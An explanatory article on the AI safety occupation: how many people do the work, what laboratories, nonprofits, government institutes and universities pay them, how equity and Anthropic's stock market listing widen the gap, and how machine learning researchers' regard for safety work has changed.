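# Pay, prestige and who goes into AI safety work

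## AI safety as an occupation, and the argument about pay and prestige

AI safety work is paid work whose main purpose is to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research on AI models, tests of what they can do, policy work, and the management, recruitment and administration that support the rest. The occupation grew slowly until about 2020 and has grown quickly since. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted about 1,100 people, up from 400 three years earlier. They work alongside, and often for, a much larger commercial industry that does capabilities work, which aims mainly to make AI systems more capable or more profitable. The two kinds of work require many of the same skills. Someone who can train a large model for a safety team can usually train one for a product team, so the pay and prestige of each job have some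 influence on who takes it.

People disagree about what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the broad view that the field includes any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on algorithmic bias and privacy as well as AI-assisted terrorism. It also shows that researchers and institutions often speak and act as if the field were mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause. The word "serious" in the definition above is closer to this narrower usage but does not settle the question. The related term "alignment" has a smaller scope. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses it for the technical problem of keeping the aims and behaviour of very capable systems compatible with human values, and treats it as one part of safety.

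The definition of AI safety work affects any comparison with other jobs because it determines whose salaries and reputations are counted. A professor who studies discrimination by algorithms and an engineer who builds filters against chatbot misuse both reduce harm from AI, but they have different employers, are admired by different people, and would have very different options if they left their jobs.

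### Who employs safety workers

Frontier laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most advanced AI models. Their safety staff work for companies whose revenue comes from capabilities. In the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI developers, OpenAI listed groups working on dangerous-capability tests, on oversight and control of models, and on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, safeguards, and a "frontier red team" that probes models for dangerous abilities. The survey form separated "immediate product safety", such as blocking attempts to trick a model into forbidden answers, from longer-range research. The apparent size of a laboratory's safety staff therefore depends on whether it counts product-safety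 jobs.

Nonprofits do much of the research and most of the advocacy outside the companies. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had 31 people on McAleese's list, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling models that may be untrustworthy, had ten. Organisations like these depend largely on donations and cannot offer equity (shares or rights to shares). Their staff have reason to watch how long the organisation's money will last. A few startups, such as the interpretability company Goodfire, do similar research and can offer shares, though nobody knows what those shares will be worth.

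Government institutes are newer. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes, set up in 2023 and 2024, as technical bodies that mainly test advanced models and have no power to regulate. At the time, the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names and are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Union's AI Office does comparable testing but is also a regulator, so some of its jobs are closer to an inspector's than a scientist's.

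In universities, professors usually lead the research, teach, and supervise the doctoral students who do much of the research. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a guide from a nonprofit that advises people on careers, notes that much useful academic work is never labelled "safety". The last group is independent researchers, who have no employer and live on grants. When a six-month grant ends, their income ends too, unless another funder has already agreed to support them.

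### How many people do it

McAleese made the latest full count of AI safety workers in September 2025. He used ordinary searches and an AI research tool to find organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time equivalents each had working on safety (two half-time workers count as one). His total was about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The curve he fitted to the technical figures since 2010 rises by 21 per cent a year.

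The count includes few laboratory staff. It lists 40 technical safety workers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, plus ten governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and none at Anthropic. McAleese inferred the technical numbers partly from the companies' published research, a method that will miss anyone whose work is not published. The university groups on the list have roughly 130 people in total. The table has rows for a couple of named individuals but none for people working independently on grants as a group.

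Readers of the analysis found errors in both directions. One, who works on technical safety in academia, objected that the figure covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, though researchers elsewhere also do plenty of safety work. McAleese agreed that he was using this figure as a proxy for the number of people doing such work. Another reader, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for that centre should have been counted. The table also lists the nonprofit Apart Research twice, once with ten people and once with forty. The academic expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting, which seems right because the method could capture so little of the work done at laboratories and universities.

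Olson (2026) offered a rival figure for the laboratories in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, and suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short digest of the column, gives her tally as about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent, with no published method. It also cites reports of some 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. McAleese had put the OpenAI figure at 25 only six months before. Hiring may explain some of this eightfold difference, but more likely the two tallies included different jobs.

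| Count | Date | Who is in it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | September 2025 | Organisations known for safety work, with a small number of laboratory staff | About 1,100 |
| Olson, as reported by Mentat | March 2026 | Full-time safety staff at four laboratories, definition undisclosed | About 373 |

The companies could settle the question but have mostly chosen not to. When the Future of Life Institute asked how many technical staff were on their safety teams, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers, and the published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", for a group that works on immediate product safety. Replacing McAleese's laboratory figures with Olson's tally would bring the total to nearly 1,400. *Safety Research & Resources*, a secondary web summary, says 80,000 Hours estimates "several thousand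 people" once laboratories and academia are fully included. A reasonable reading is that between one thousand and several thousand people do AI safety work, and that most of the uncertainty is about staff numbers at the employers with the most money.

### How people enter

A newcomer often begins with a course or reading group, then applies for a fellowship, a fixed-term training or research placement that usually comes with a stipend and a mentor. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit that studies AI policy, runs a full-time, three-month fellowship. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, a record 74 people took part that year, in Washington and London, and alumni of its programmes went on to work for employers including Google DeepMind and the US Senate. Running such programmes is a form of field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding or connecting people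 in a field rather than doing its research.

Others skip this stage. 80,000 Hours advises strong software engineers to apply for some research jobs immediately. It quotes a rule of thumb from Google DeepMind's safety team that an engineer who can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours would probably get an interview there. People who lead research nearly always have a doctorate. Personal connections help as well. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, complains that most advice on getting into frontier AI is written for people who are already doctoral students or laboratory interns, or who have a referral, and lists programmes open to everyone else. Several of the newest are for people in mid-career, including a paid placement at Anthropic for established technical leaders and a fellowship for senior security professionals. The difficulty of winning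 a place also affects who can afford to try.

Many of these routes grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and then try to do it. Ahmed and co-authors (2024) traced this connection in a study of the field's "epistemic culture", the shared values and habits by which a community decides what it knows. They argue that people drawn to effective altruism, to longtermism (the view that the long-run future matters enormously) and to the study of threats to human survival merged into a single community around AI safety. They examine that community's career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. The paper opens with a sketch of a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and realises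 how much the same circle of people has shaped both the career and the wider debate.

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, helped this community by financing many of its organisations and members before the exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and co-authors found the community still thriving afterwards, with members spread across companies, universities and policy organisations. Because they studied practices and ideas, their work doesn't show what share of today's safety workers came in this way, and the field has at least doubled since the period they describe. Their study does explain an odd feature of the occupation: for years the people who advised newcomers, the people who funded them and the people who read their work belonged to much the same social world. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that researchers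 worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, which let them escape academia's baggage but perhaps meant giving up some of its strengths.

### The terms of the comparison

*Total compensation* is salary plus bonus, benefits and equity. A machine learning engineer at a software company who earns $200,000 in salary and another $100,000 a year in shares would give up a third of her pay by moving to a safety nonprofit that matched only her salary.

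How much she would give up depends on her *outside offer*, the best job she could have instead. Hers might be a post at a frontier lab. A philosophy graduate who applies to the same nonprofit may have no better option than a temporary lectureship, so the same salary could be a pay cut for her and a pay rise for him.

*Mission motivation* is the value a worker places on the purpose of the work, measured by the pay they would give up for it. If the engineer would do safety research for $240,000 a year but would want $300,000 for the same work in advertising, her mission motivation is worth $60,000 a year. This calculation is valid only if the jobs are otherwise alike, since people also accept less money for shorter hours, smarter colleagues or a city they like.

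*Career capital* means the skills, credentials and contacts from one job that help a person get the next. Two years of training large models at a commercial firm may later qualify someone for a safety team. 80,000 Hours suggests that many readers take an ordinary machine learning job to find out whether the work suits them.

A *selection effect* is a change in who applies for or accepts a job, as distinct from a change in how hard people work once they have it. For example, higher salaries at a nonprofit have a selection effect if they lead engineers from large technology firms to apply, but not if they only lead current staff to work longer hours.

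*Prestige* is the esteem that a job brings from a particular audience, so nobody can check the claim that safety work lacks prestige without knowing whose esteem is meant. A researcher who publishes on the field's web forums may be well known to other safety researchers but unknown to the professors on a university hiring committee, who look for papers at machine learning conferences. A job at a frontier laboratory may impress those professors and the researcher's parents, while an activist who wants the laboratories closed considers it a disgrace.

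### The argument in four premises

People who worry about the supply of talent in AI safety often reason that the work is badly rewarded, that good people therefore go elsewhere, and that better rewards would bring them back. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

Premise 1: AI safety jobs pay less than the jobs that the same people could otherwise have.

Premise 2: AI safety jobs carry less prestige than those alternatives.

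Premise 3: These differences change who enters the field, who stays out, and which employers people choose.

Premise 4: Raising the pay and prestige of AI safety work would improve the field.

Conclusion: Funders and employers who want better safety work should raise both.

The first two premises are comparisons, and they can't be tested until their terms are specified. For pay, that means naming the employer and comparing total compensation, not just salary, with a realistic outside offer. For prestige, it means naming the audience. Jobs in the field range from positions at a company with valuable shares to research on a six-month grant, so either premise may be true of some jobs and false of others.

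Premise 3 is a causal claim that does not follow from the other two. A pay gap that deters nobody has no effect on who enters the field. A gap might also move people within the field, for example from nonprofits to laboratories, without changing its size. That would matter a good deal to a nonprofit, but may or may not matter to the field as a whole.

Premise 4 moves from describing the current situation to claiming what would improve it. "Improve" could mean more people, abler people, or people in more useful places, and a change that achieves one of these may not achieve the others. The premise also assumes that the field can absorb the people whom better rewards attract. 80,000 Hours names a shortage of managers as one reason jobs are hard to get, and where managers are scarce, more applicants do not by themselves produce more research. Some people in the field fear instead that better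 rewards would succeed in attracting people but cause dilution, a fall in the field's average understanding or commitment as it grows or becomes more attractive.

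## How much AI safety jobs pay compared with commercial AI jobs

The first premise is that AI safety jobs pay less than the other jobs the same people could get. Whether that is true depends on which other job is meant. A safety researcher at OpenAI might compare her pay with that of a colleague who works on making the models more capable, with what a nonprofit, government institute or university would pay her for similar research, or with incomes in ordinary professions. Most of the evidence about AI employers comes from job adverts, which give a range for base salary and mention equity without putting a value on it, so most of the gap doesn't show up in them.

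### Safety and capabilities staff at the same laboratory

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish salary ranges, so it is fairly easy to compare teams within each company. OpenAI's safety adverts include *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, for someone to prepare for AI systems that speed up AI research, and *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, for someone to catch unsafe behaviour early in a model's training. Its capabilities adverts include *Researcher, Training*, which covers the design of its flagship models, and three for the later training that teaches models to reason and to act as agents: *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026) and *Researcher, Context* (2026).

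The nearest equivalents at Anthropic are *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), *Research Engineer (Senior Staff+), Safeguards Labs* (2026), and *Research Engineer, Pretraining*. The Safeguards Labs job is for senior people who develop defences against misuse. All the figures below are 2026 base salaries, without equity.

| Employer | Post | Kind of work | Month | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
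| OpenAI | Recursive Self-Improvement Safety | Safety | October | $380,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | Pretraining Safety | Safety | June | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Training | Capabilities | November | $300,000–$600,000 |
| OpenAI | RL/Reasoning | Capabilities | November | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Agent Post-Training | Capabilities | April | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Context | Capabilities | May | $250,000–$380,000 |
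| Anthropic | Alignment | Safety | June | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic | Safeguards Labs (senior) | Safety | July | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining | Capabilities | June | $350,000–$850,000 |

At OpenAI, safety and capabilities jobs pay about the same. The pay range for pretraining safety is identical to the ranges for reasoning and agents. The self-improvement job has a higher minimum than any of the capabilities jobs but a lower maximum than the Training team's, and the midpoints of those two ranges are only $10,000 apart. OpenAI offers the same $380,000 to $500,000 for research on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models.

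Anthropic's pay ranges are harder to interpret because they keep changing. In spring 2025, a job board listed Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* role at $280,000 to $690,000, while the maximum for *Research Engineer, Pre-training* was $340,000. By January 2026, the pre-training role had the higher range, at $340,000 to $425,000, compared with $315,000 to $340,000 for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. Anthropic had raised the alignment range to $350,000 to $500,000 by March and doubled the pre-training maximum by June.

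The clearest case of higher pay for capabilities work also dates from that January, when Anthropic was offering $500,000 to $850,000 to people who build the simulated environments in which models learn by trial and error. The lowest salary for that post was $160,000 above the highest for alignment. But the post may have called for more senior people, and six months later the top salary for the safeguards post had also reached $850,000.

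The published salaries therefore don't support the claim that laboratories underpay their safety staff. But the adverts can't rule it out, because a company may place someone near the bottom of a range with an $850,000 ceiling, and the adverts don't state how many shares each team gets.

OpenAI's best-known safety vacancy, *Head of Preparedness*, offered a base salary of $555,000 plus equity to lead the small team that measures and limits the most severe dangers from new models. Fortune (2025) reported on the salary and quoted the chief executive, Sam Altman, warning that the job would be stressful. A year later, OpenAI's Training team listed a range of up to $600,000 for a researcher with no stated management duties, so the Head of Preparedness salary is weak evidence that OpenAI pays extra for safety.

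### What nonprofits pay

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is an example of how much an employer can pay without offering shares. In 2024 it advertised salaries of $158,000 to $365,000 for research scientists and $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers. The equivalent 2025 advert, *ML Research Engineer/Scientist*, offered $180,000 to $276,000.

By March 2026 the range in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* had jumped to $250,000 to $450,000, with a note that METR might pay exceptional researchers much more. A revised version, METR's *Member of Technical Staff*, raised this to between $285,548 and $503,116, and in August METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* gave the same range in round numbers. The minimum was now 81 per cent higher, and the maximum 38 per cent higher, than for the 2024 research scientist post. Part of the increase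 came from METR merging several posts, including research stream lead, into one advert, so the newer range covers some more senior people.

METR now promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. The published figures support this, as METR's maximum is about $3,000 higher than Anthropic's for alignment work. The page also lists a generous retirement contribution, catered meals and 21 weeks of parental leave, but no equity. METR has still had trouble filling its posts.

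METR has only a few dozen staff. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, collected broader pay data covering many AI safety and effective altruism organisations from 2019 to 2023. He took the figures from the news organisation ProPublica's public database of Form 990 tax returns. American nonprofits must file this form every year and disclose what they pay their officers, directors, trustees, key employees and highest-paid other staff above $100,000.

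The most common pay in 2023 was about $178,000. Kidd concluded that these organisations pay well but inconsistently, since employers of similar size paid different amounts for equivalent roles. He gave Redwood Research and FAR AI, another research nonprofit, as an example, and guessed that the difference came mainly from how much funding each had.

Many people who earn less than $100,000 are missing from these data. Kidd thought that this hardly affected the yearly medians, because pay seemed to follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high earners. That seems too optimistic. A form that lists mainly an organisation's leaders and best-paid staff can't reveal what a typical employee earns, whatever the shape of the curve. (The peak of a lognormal curve lies below its median, so if he was right about the shape, the median for people on the forms was somewhat above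 $178,000.)

Kidd also excluded OpenAI's nonprofit because he did not consider it an AI safety nonprofit and its best-paid staff worked for the commercial arm. He included Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, although its highest earners were probably employees of a separate company. The data cover other causes as well as AI safety and end before METR's large increases.

Nonprofit status does not itself keep salaries this low, since a nonprofit can pay whatever its donors are willing to fund. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2016, when it paid one top researcher over $1.9 million and another, Ian Goodfellow, more than $800,000 for part of a year. It spent $11 million that year, over $7 million of it on salaries and benefits, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*.

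### Government institutes and universities

The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation are parts of government, so they can't offer shares, and public-sector rules limit their salaries. The British institute competes with Anthropic, which has advertised £250,000 to £270,000 before equity for what appears to be alignment research, and the same range for pre-training. In the United States, a researcher with an offer from Anthropic's alignment team can expect at least $350,000 before equity. To hire such people, a government institute has to rely on something other than money, such as its access to unreleased models or its influence on policy.

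Universities pay even less, at least for young researchers. A postdoctoral researcher in AI earns around $50,000 a year, according to *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. METR's minimum is more than five times that. The comparison is a little unfair, since a postdoc is a temporary post for people who hope to become professors, and professors earn more. But a postdoc who studies how to detect deception in language models could do much the same research at METR, so for them an AI safety nonprofit pays better than a university.

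### Shares, and what Anthropic's listing changed

Epoch AI also estimates, roughly, that most researchers at frontier laboratories earn about a million dollars a year. It bases this on what OpenAI employees at two middle levels report to Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data. The advertised base salaries for OpenAI researchers are mostly between $300,000 and $500,000. If both figures are about right, equity and bonuses make up half or more of a typical researcher's total pay, so a nonprofit can match a laboratory's base salary and still pay half as much in total.

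Equity can also grow in value after an employee signs the contract. A few years later, a fixed number of shares in a small company may be worth many times what she expected. METR's staff can't gain in this way, however successful METR becomes.

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 showed how large this effect can be. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reported, citing the company's official filing, that employees held around 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. That price averaged $2.91, and the company sold its shares to the public at $83, so the options were worth about $80 each on average, or some $144 billion in total. Employees also held over 1.1 billion units of other equity, worth a further $91 billion if each unit stands for one share.

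Press estimates of the total differ widely. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) put it at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees. Four days later, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) reported a gain of $430 billion. The higher figure probably includes the stakes of the seven founders, each worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the founders' stakes and the staff's equity together come to about $440 billion.

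The $44 million average is a poor guide to what a typical employee has, because former employees own some of the equity and people who joined early hold far more than recent recruits. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million each, including 600 with more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is just over half the staff, the median employee would have roughly $10 million or less. Ten million dollars is still about twenty years' pay at the top of METR's range.

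After the listing, people who had turned down Anthropic in 2022 to work at a nonprofit could calculate how much money they had given up. New recruits can't expect options at $2.91 and have no reason to expect their shares to multiply in the same way. For them, the main benefit of the listing is the ability to sell their shares. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day, and may sell another 35 per cent after the company announces its results for 2026. An engineer with a mortgage has less reason to discount shares that trade every day than shares in a private company, which she might wait years to sell. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stakes, and some of that money may eventually reach safety nonprofits.

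### Four years at METR or at a laboratory

Suppose a researcher has two offers. METR offers $503,116 a year, the top of its range. An AI lab offers $500,000 a year, the top of Anthropic's range for alignment work, plus shares worth $2 million on the day she signs. A quarter of the shares become hers at the end of each year. The $2 million is an assumption that brings her total compensation to $1 million a year, matching Epoch AI's estimate.

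The calculation also assumes that she stays for four years at either employer, that neither salary rises, and that the laboratory gives her no bonus or further shares. She sells each batch of shares as soon as she receives it. Any change in the share price happens soon after she signs and lasts for the rest of the four years. Tax, inflation, retirement contributions and other benefits are ignored.

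Over four years at the laboratory, she earns 4 × $500,000 plus shares worth *m* × $2,000,000, where *m* is the share price as a fraction of its value on the day she signs. Over four years at METR, she earns 4 × $503,116, or $2,012,464.

| What happens to the shares | *m* | Laboratory | METR | Laboratory minus METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They double | 2 | $6,000,000 | $2,012,464 | $3,987,536 |
| No change | 1 | $4,000,000 | $2,012,464 | $1,987,536 |
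| They lose half their value | 0.5 | $3,000,000 | $2,012,464 | $987,536 |
| They lose 90 per cent | 0.1 | $2,200,000 | $2,012,464 | $187,536 |
| They become worthless | 0 | $2,000,000 | $2,012,464 | −$12,464 |

METR pays more only if the shares lose more than 99 per cent of their value. Because the salaries are nearly equal, even a risk-averse person would conclude that the job with shares pays better.

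The result depends on the assumption that both employers would put her at the top of their ranges. If the laboratory put her at the bottom of its range, on $350,000, METR would pay more once the shares had lost about 69 per cent of their value. That would be a severe fall, but shares in a young company can move fast. Anthropic's opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed 13 per cent lower. The result also depends on how long she stays. If she resigned from the laboratory after one year, with the share price unchanged, she would have received $1 million and would forfeit shares worth another $1.5 million.

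Few people at nonprofits earn as much as the top of METR's salary range. Someone earning $178,000 a year, the typical salary in Kidd's data, would make $712,000 in four years. The laboratory's salary alone would come to nearly three times as much over the same period.

### Why a few researchers earn tens of millions

The researcher in this example is an ordinary employee for a frontier lab. Epoch AI puts the pay of the most sought-after researchers at over $30 million a year, and mentions reports that Meta offered $100 million packages to recruit people from OpenAI. It attributes this pay to what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability produce huge differences in income, and doesn't think the pay shows that these researchers are thirty or a hundred times better than their colleagues.

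The effect requires that one person's work can reach a very large market, as a singer's recordings do, and that several good people can't easily replace one excellent person. Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions. An improvement to a model reaches all of its users at once, and ChatGPT alone had almost a billion users when the essay appeared. Superstars are hard to replace because a laboratory has only enough computing power for a limited number of large experiments. Suppose it can run ten at a time, and a very good researcher would learn something useful from two of them and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers would still yield only two insights, so the laboratory will pay a great deal for a superstar.

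Competition between laboratories raises top researchers' pay further, because each laboratory hopes for enormous gains if it gets ahead. Epoch AI adds that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and that many of these researchers also manage teams. It acknowledges that nobody has a good measure of researcher quality, so it is hard to tell how much of the pay gap comes from the superstar effect and how much from real differences in ability.

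The explanation is plausible. A company can recover a superstar's pay from the customers who use its models, but METR, a nonprofit, publishes many of its evaluations for anyone to read and earns nothing from most of the people who benefit. Even if the same researcher were just as valuable to the world at METR, it would have no comparable revenue to pay her. The pay gap for this small group would therefore remain even if every safety nonprofit matched the laboratories' ordinary salaries.

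### How nonprofits decide what to pay

During a hiring round in October 2023, staff at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) held a public question-and-answer session, *AMA* (2023). They said they tried to set pay so that it would be neither the main reason to work there nor the main reason to consider leaving. They based this on what a candidate could earn in "reasonable alternatives", meaning other foundations, universities and well-paying nonprofits. They left out finance and technology because, they said, pay is the main factor in recruiting there.

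Open Philanthropy set pay using Croner, a salary survey of large foundations. It aimed for the 75th percentile and added a modest amount for staff in San Francisco and Washington.

The rule's effect depends almost entirely on which alternatives count as reasonable. A former teacher who could work at another foundation would find the offer generous. But the survey leaves out what a machine learning engineer could earn at Google, so pay might well be her main reason to leave.

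One questioner in the session raised a version of this objection, writing that technical safety researchers at various nonprofits were earning roughly $100,000 to $400,000 and that most comparable jobs had a higher maximum salary than Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy largely agreed about the technical posts. It planned a separate pay scale for them and had already raised the advertised salaries moderately. It was responding to pay at other safety nonprofits, and still did not aim to match the laboratories.

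Other organisations use different benchmarks for pay. MATS compared its salaries with general market data from Payfactors, a company that sells pay information, and METR now compares its salaries with the laboratories'. Each choice affects the other nonprofits because they all recruit from the same small group of people. When one nonprofit bases its pay on the laboratories', its salaries become a "reasonable alternative" for staff at the rest. Open Philanthropy's response in 2023 is a small example of this.

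### Compared with ordinary professions

The questioner listed transit police in the San Francisco Bay Area, who earned $123,000 to $203,000, among comparable jobs to suggest that Open Philanthropy's salaries were low. The comparison also shows how unusual pay in this part of the economy is, since METR's lowest advertised salary for technical staff in 2026, $250,000, is $47,000 more than the top of that police scale. METR pays well even within AI. The middle of its range is about $394,000, while the median of 92 research engineer salaries on Fast AI Jobs, the job board that carried the Anthropic safeguards advert, is $300,000.

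Support staff earn less, but still well by most standards. In 2024 METR's *Head of Operations* listed a salary of $209,000 to $276,000. The bottom of that range matches the questioner's figure for a senior researcher at GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving advertised a remote grants associate job at $123,000. A grants associate whose alternative was a job at another charity may give up nothing, while an engineer who leaves a frontier laboratory for METR gives up her shares but keeps a salary that few other professions offer.

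## How machine learning researchers and the wider public regard AI safety work

Prestige has no published measure comparable to salary ranges. The evidence for the second premise, that AI safety jobs carry less prestige than the alternatives, comes from memoirs, interviews and opinion surveys. Most of it concerns machine learning researchers, whose opinion matters because they supervise students, review papers and decide whom universities hire. They think much better of AI safety than they did in the early 2010s. It is less clear whether they would respect a colleague who made a career of it, because the main surveys did not include that question.

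### From fringe concern to technical problem

David Krueger, now a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, was already worried that AI could cause human extinction when he arrived there as a master's student in 2013. He joined one of the world's leading groups for deep learning, the method behind today's AI. He recalls in his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), that most of the experts there hadn't considered the risk. He had thought they might have good reasons not to worry, or might even look forward to AI replacing humanity. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI arrived, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

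The arguments began in earnest after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a book about how AI might far exceed human intelligence and then wipe people out. Press coverage made the subject better known but not more respectable. Krueger, then a master's student, recalls that virtually all AI researchers resented the coverage as ignorant speculation. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors and now a prominent advocate for reducing these risks, thought people read too much science fiction. Krueger objected on the group's mailing list, and 66 replies followed, 21 of them his own and 11 from Bengio. Bengio was willing to debate the subject, but at first, Krueger writes, nearly everyone he argued with mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering.

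By about 2016, people were more polite to Krueger about his work. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared that year, and a leading machine learning conference held its first workshop on the subject. Strangers at conferences would call his topic cool and then talk about their own. Krueger says that later, at every conference he went to, half a dozen students would tell him they wanted to study alignment but their professors had called it a waste of time. He had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning, so some of the discouragement was probably supervisors' ordinary caution about an unproven subject.

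Large language models changed this. From 2020, models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many useful things, but getting them to do so took specialised skill. Making a model do what its user wanted became a technical problem with obvious commercial value. In Krueger's account, researchers came to accept that there was an alignment problem but still denied that it threatened human survival, so the part of the field that made products work gained respect first. But by 2022, long-established professors were approaching him with fears about extinction. The next year he initiated a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

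Krueger's account is worth checking against other sources because it presents him as having been right. He also told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the topic had long been taboo and that researchers feared for their careers if they discussed it, but this doesn't independently confirm his account. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard and a more independent source, told Transformer that academics had felt the sort of suspicion people feel towards someone who wants to convert them to a religion.

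In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Nicholas Carlini recalls disagreeing with people who worried about the risks of AI, but without scorn for their work. In 2019, when he was a machine learning researcher at Google, he represented the company in a discussion of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI had released in stages for fear of misuse. He went to argue that this caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no harm, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons: the model was too incompetent to be dangerous, and the people who worried about its successors had a point.

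Issawiki's *Is AI safety no longer a scenius?* (2021) appears to contradict Krueger. Issawiki complains that AI safety had already become "professionalized and prestigious" and was no longer a "scenius", a small, friendly creative community. The comparison is with the years before 2013, when volunteers did almost all the work, and Issawiki doesn't say who considered the field prestigious. Both accounts could be true, because a paid research job could impress other people who cared about AI safety while professors were still advising their students against the subject.

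### What researchers say in surveys

Surveys suggest more support than these recollections do. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes repeated surveys by AI Impacts, a research group with an interest in existential risk. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants from six leading conferences and journals.

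*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey sent in mid-2024 to almost 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) had only 111 respondents, two thirds of them academics, but asked more detailed questions about safety.

| Survey | Question or statement | Answer |
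|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | How much should AI safety be prioritised relative to today? | 68% said more |
| Grace and colleagues | How much should society prioritise AI safety research, relative to now? | 70% said more |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
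| Field | Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% agreed |

Not all of these answers measure prestige. A professor can believe that a problem matters without thinking well of the research on it, or respect the research without considering it a sensible career. She might take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, but find most papers about it weak and advise her best student to choose another topic.

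Researchers clearly believe that AI safety matters, and more of them do than before. In AI Impacts surveys, the share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result, but they defined safety broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, which few engineers would object to. AI Impacts counted only research aimed primarily at reducing risks and not at making AI more capable.

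The 3.4 per cent in the table seems to support a different conclusion. O'Donovan and colleagues take it to show that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology, and that public debate gives extinction too much prominence. They also object to AI Impacts asking researchers for the probability of human extinction, arguing that expertise in AI doesn't make people good at forecasting. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* adds that AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers suspect the effective altruism movement influenced the questions.

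Grace and colleagues tried to avoid attracting only worried people by describing the topic in their invitations as the future of AI progress and by paying participants $50. They found that only about 10 per cent had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence against a biased sample, but it doesn't show whether the questions were slanted. The objection to forecasting doesn't apply to the 70 per cent figure, because the question about priorities didn't ask for a probability.

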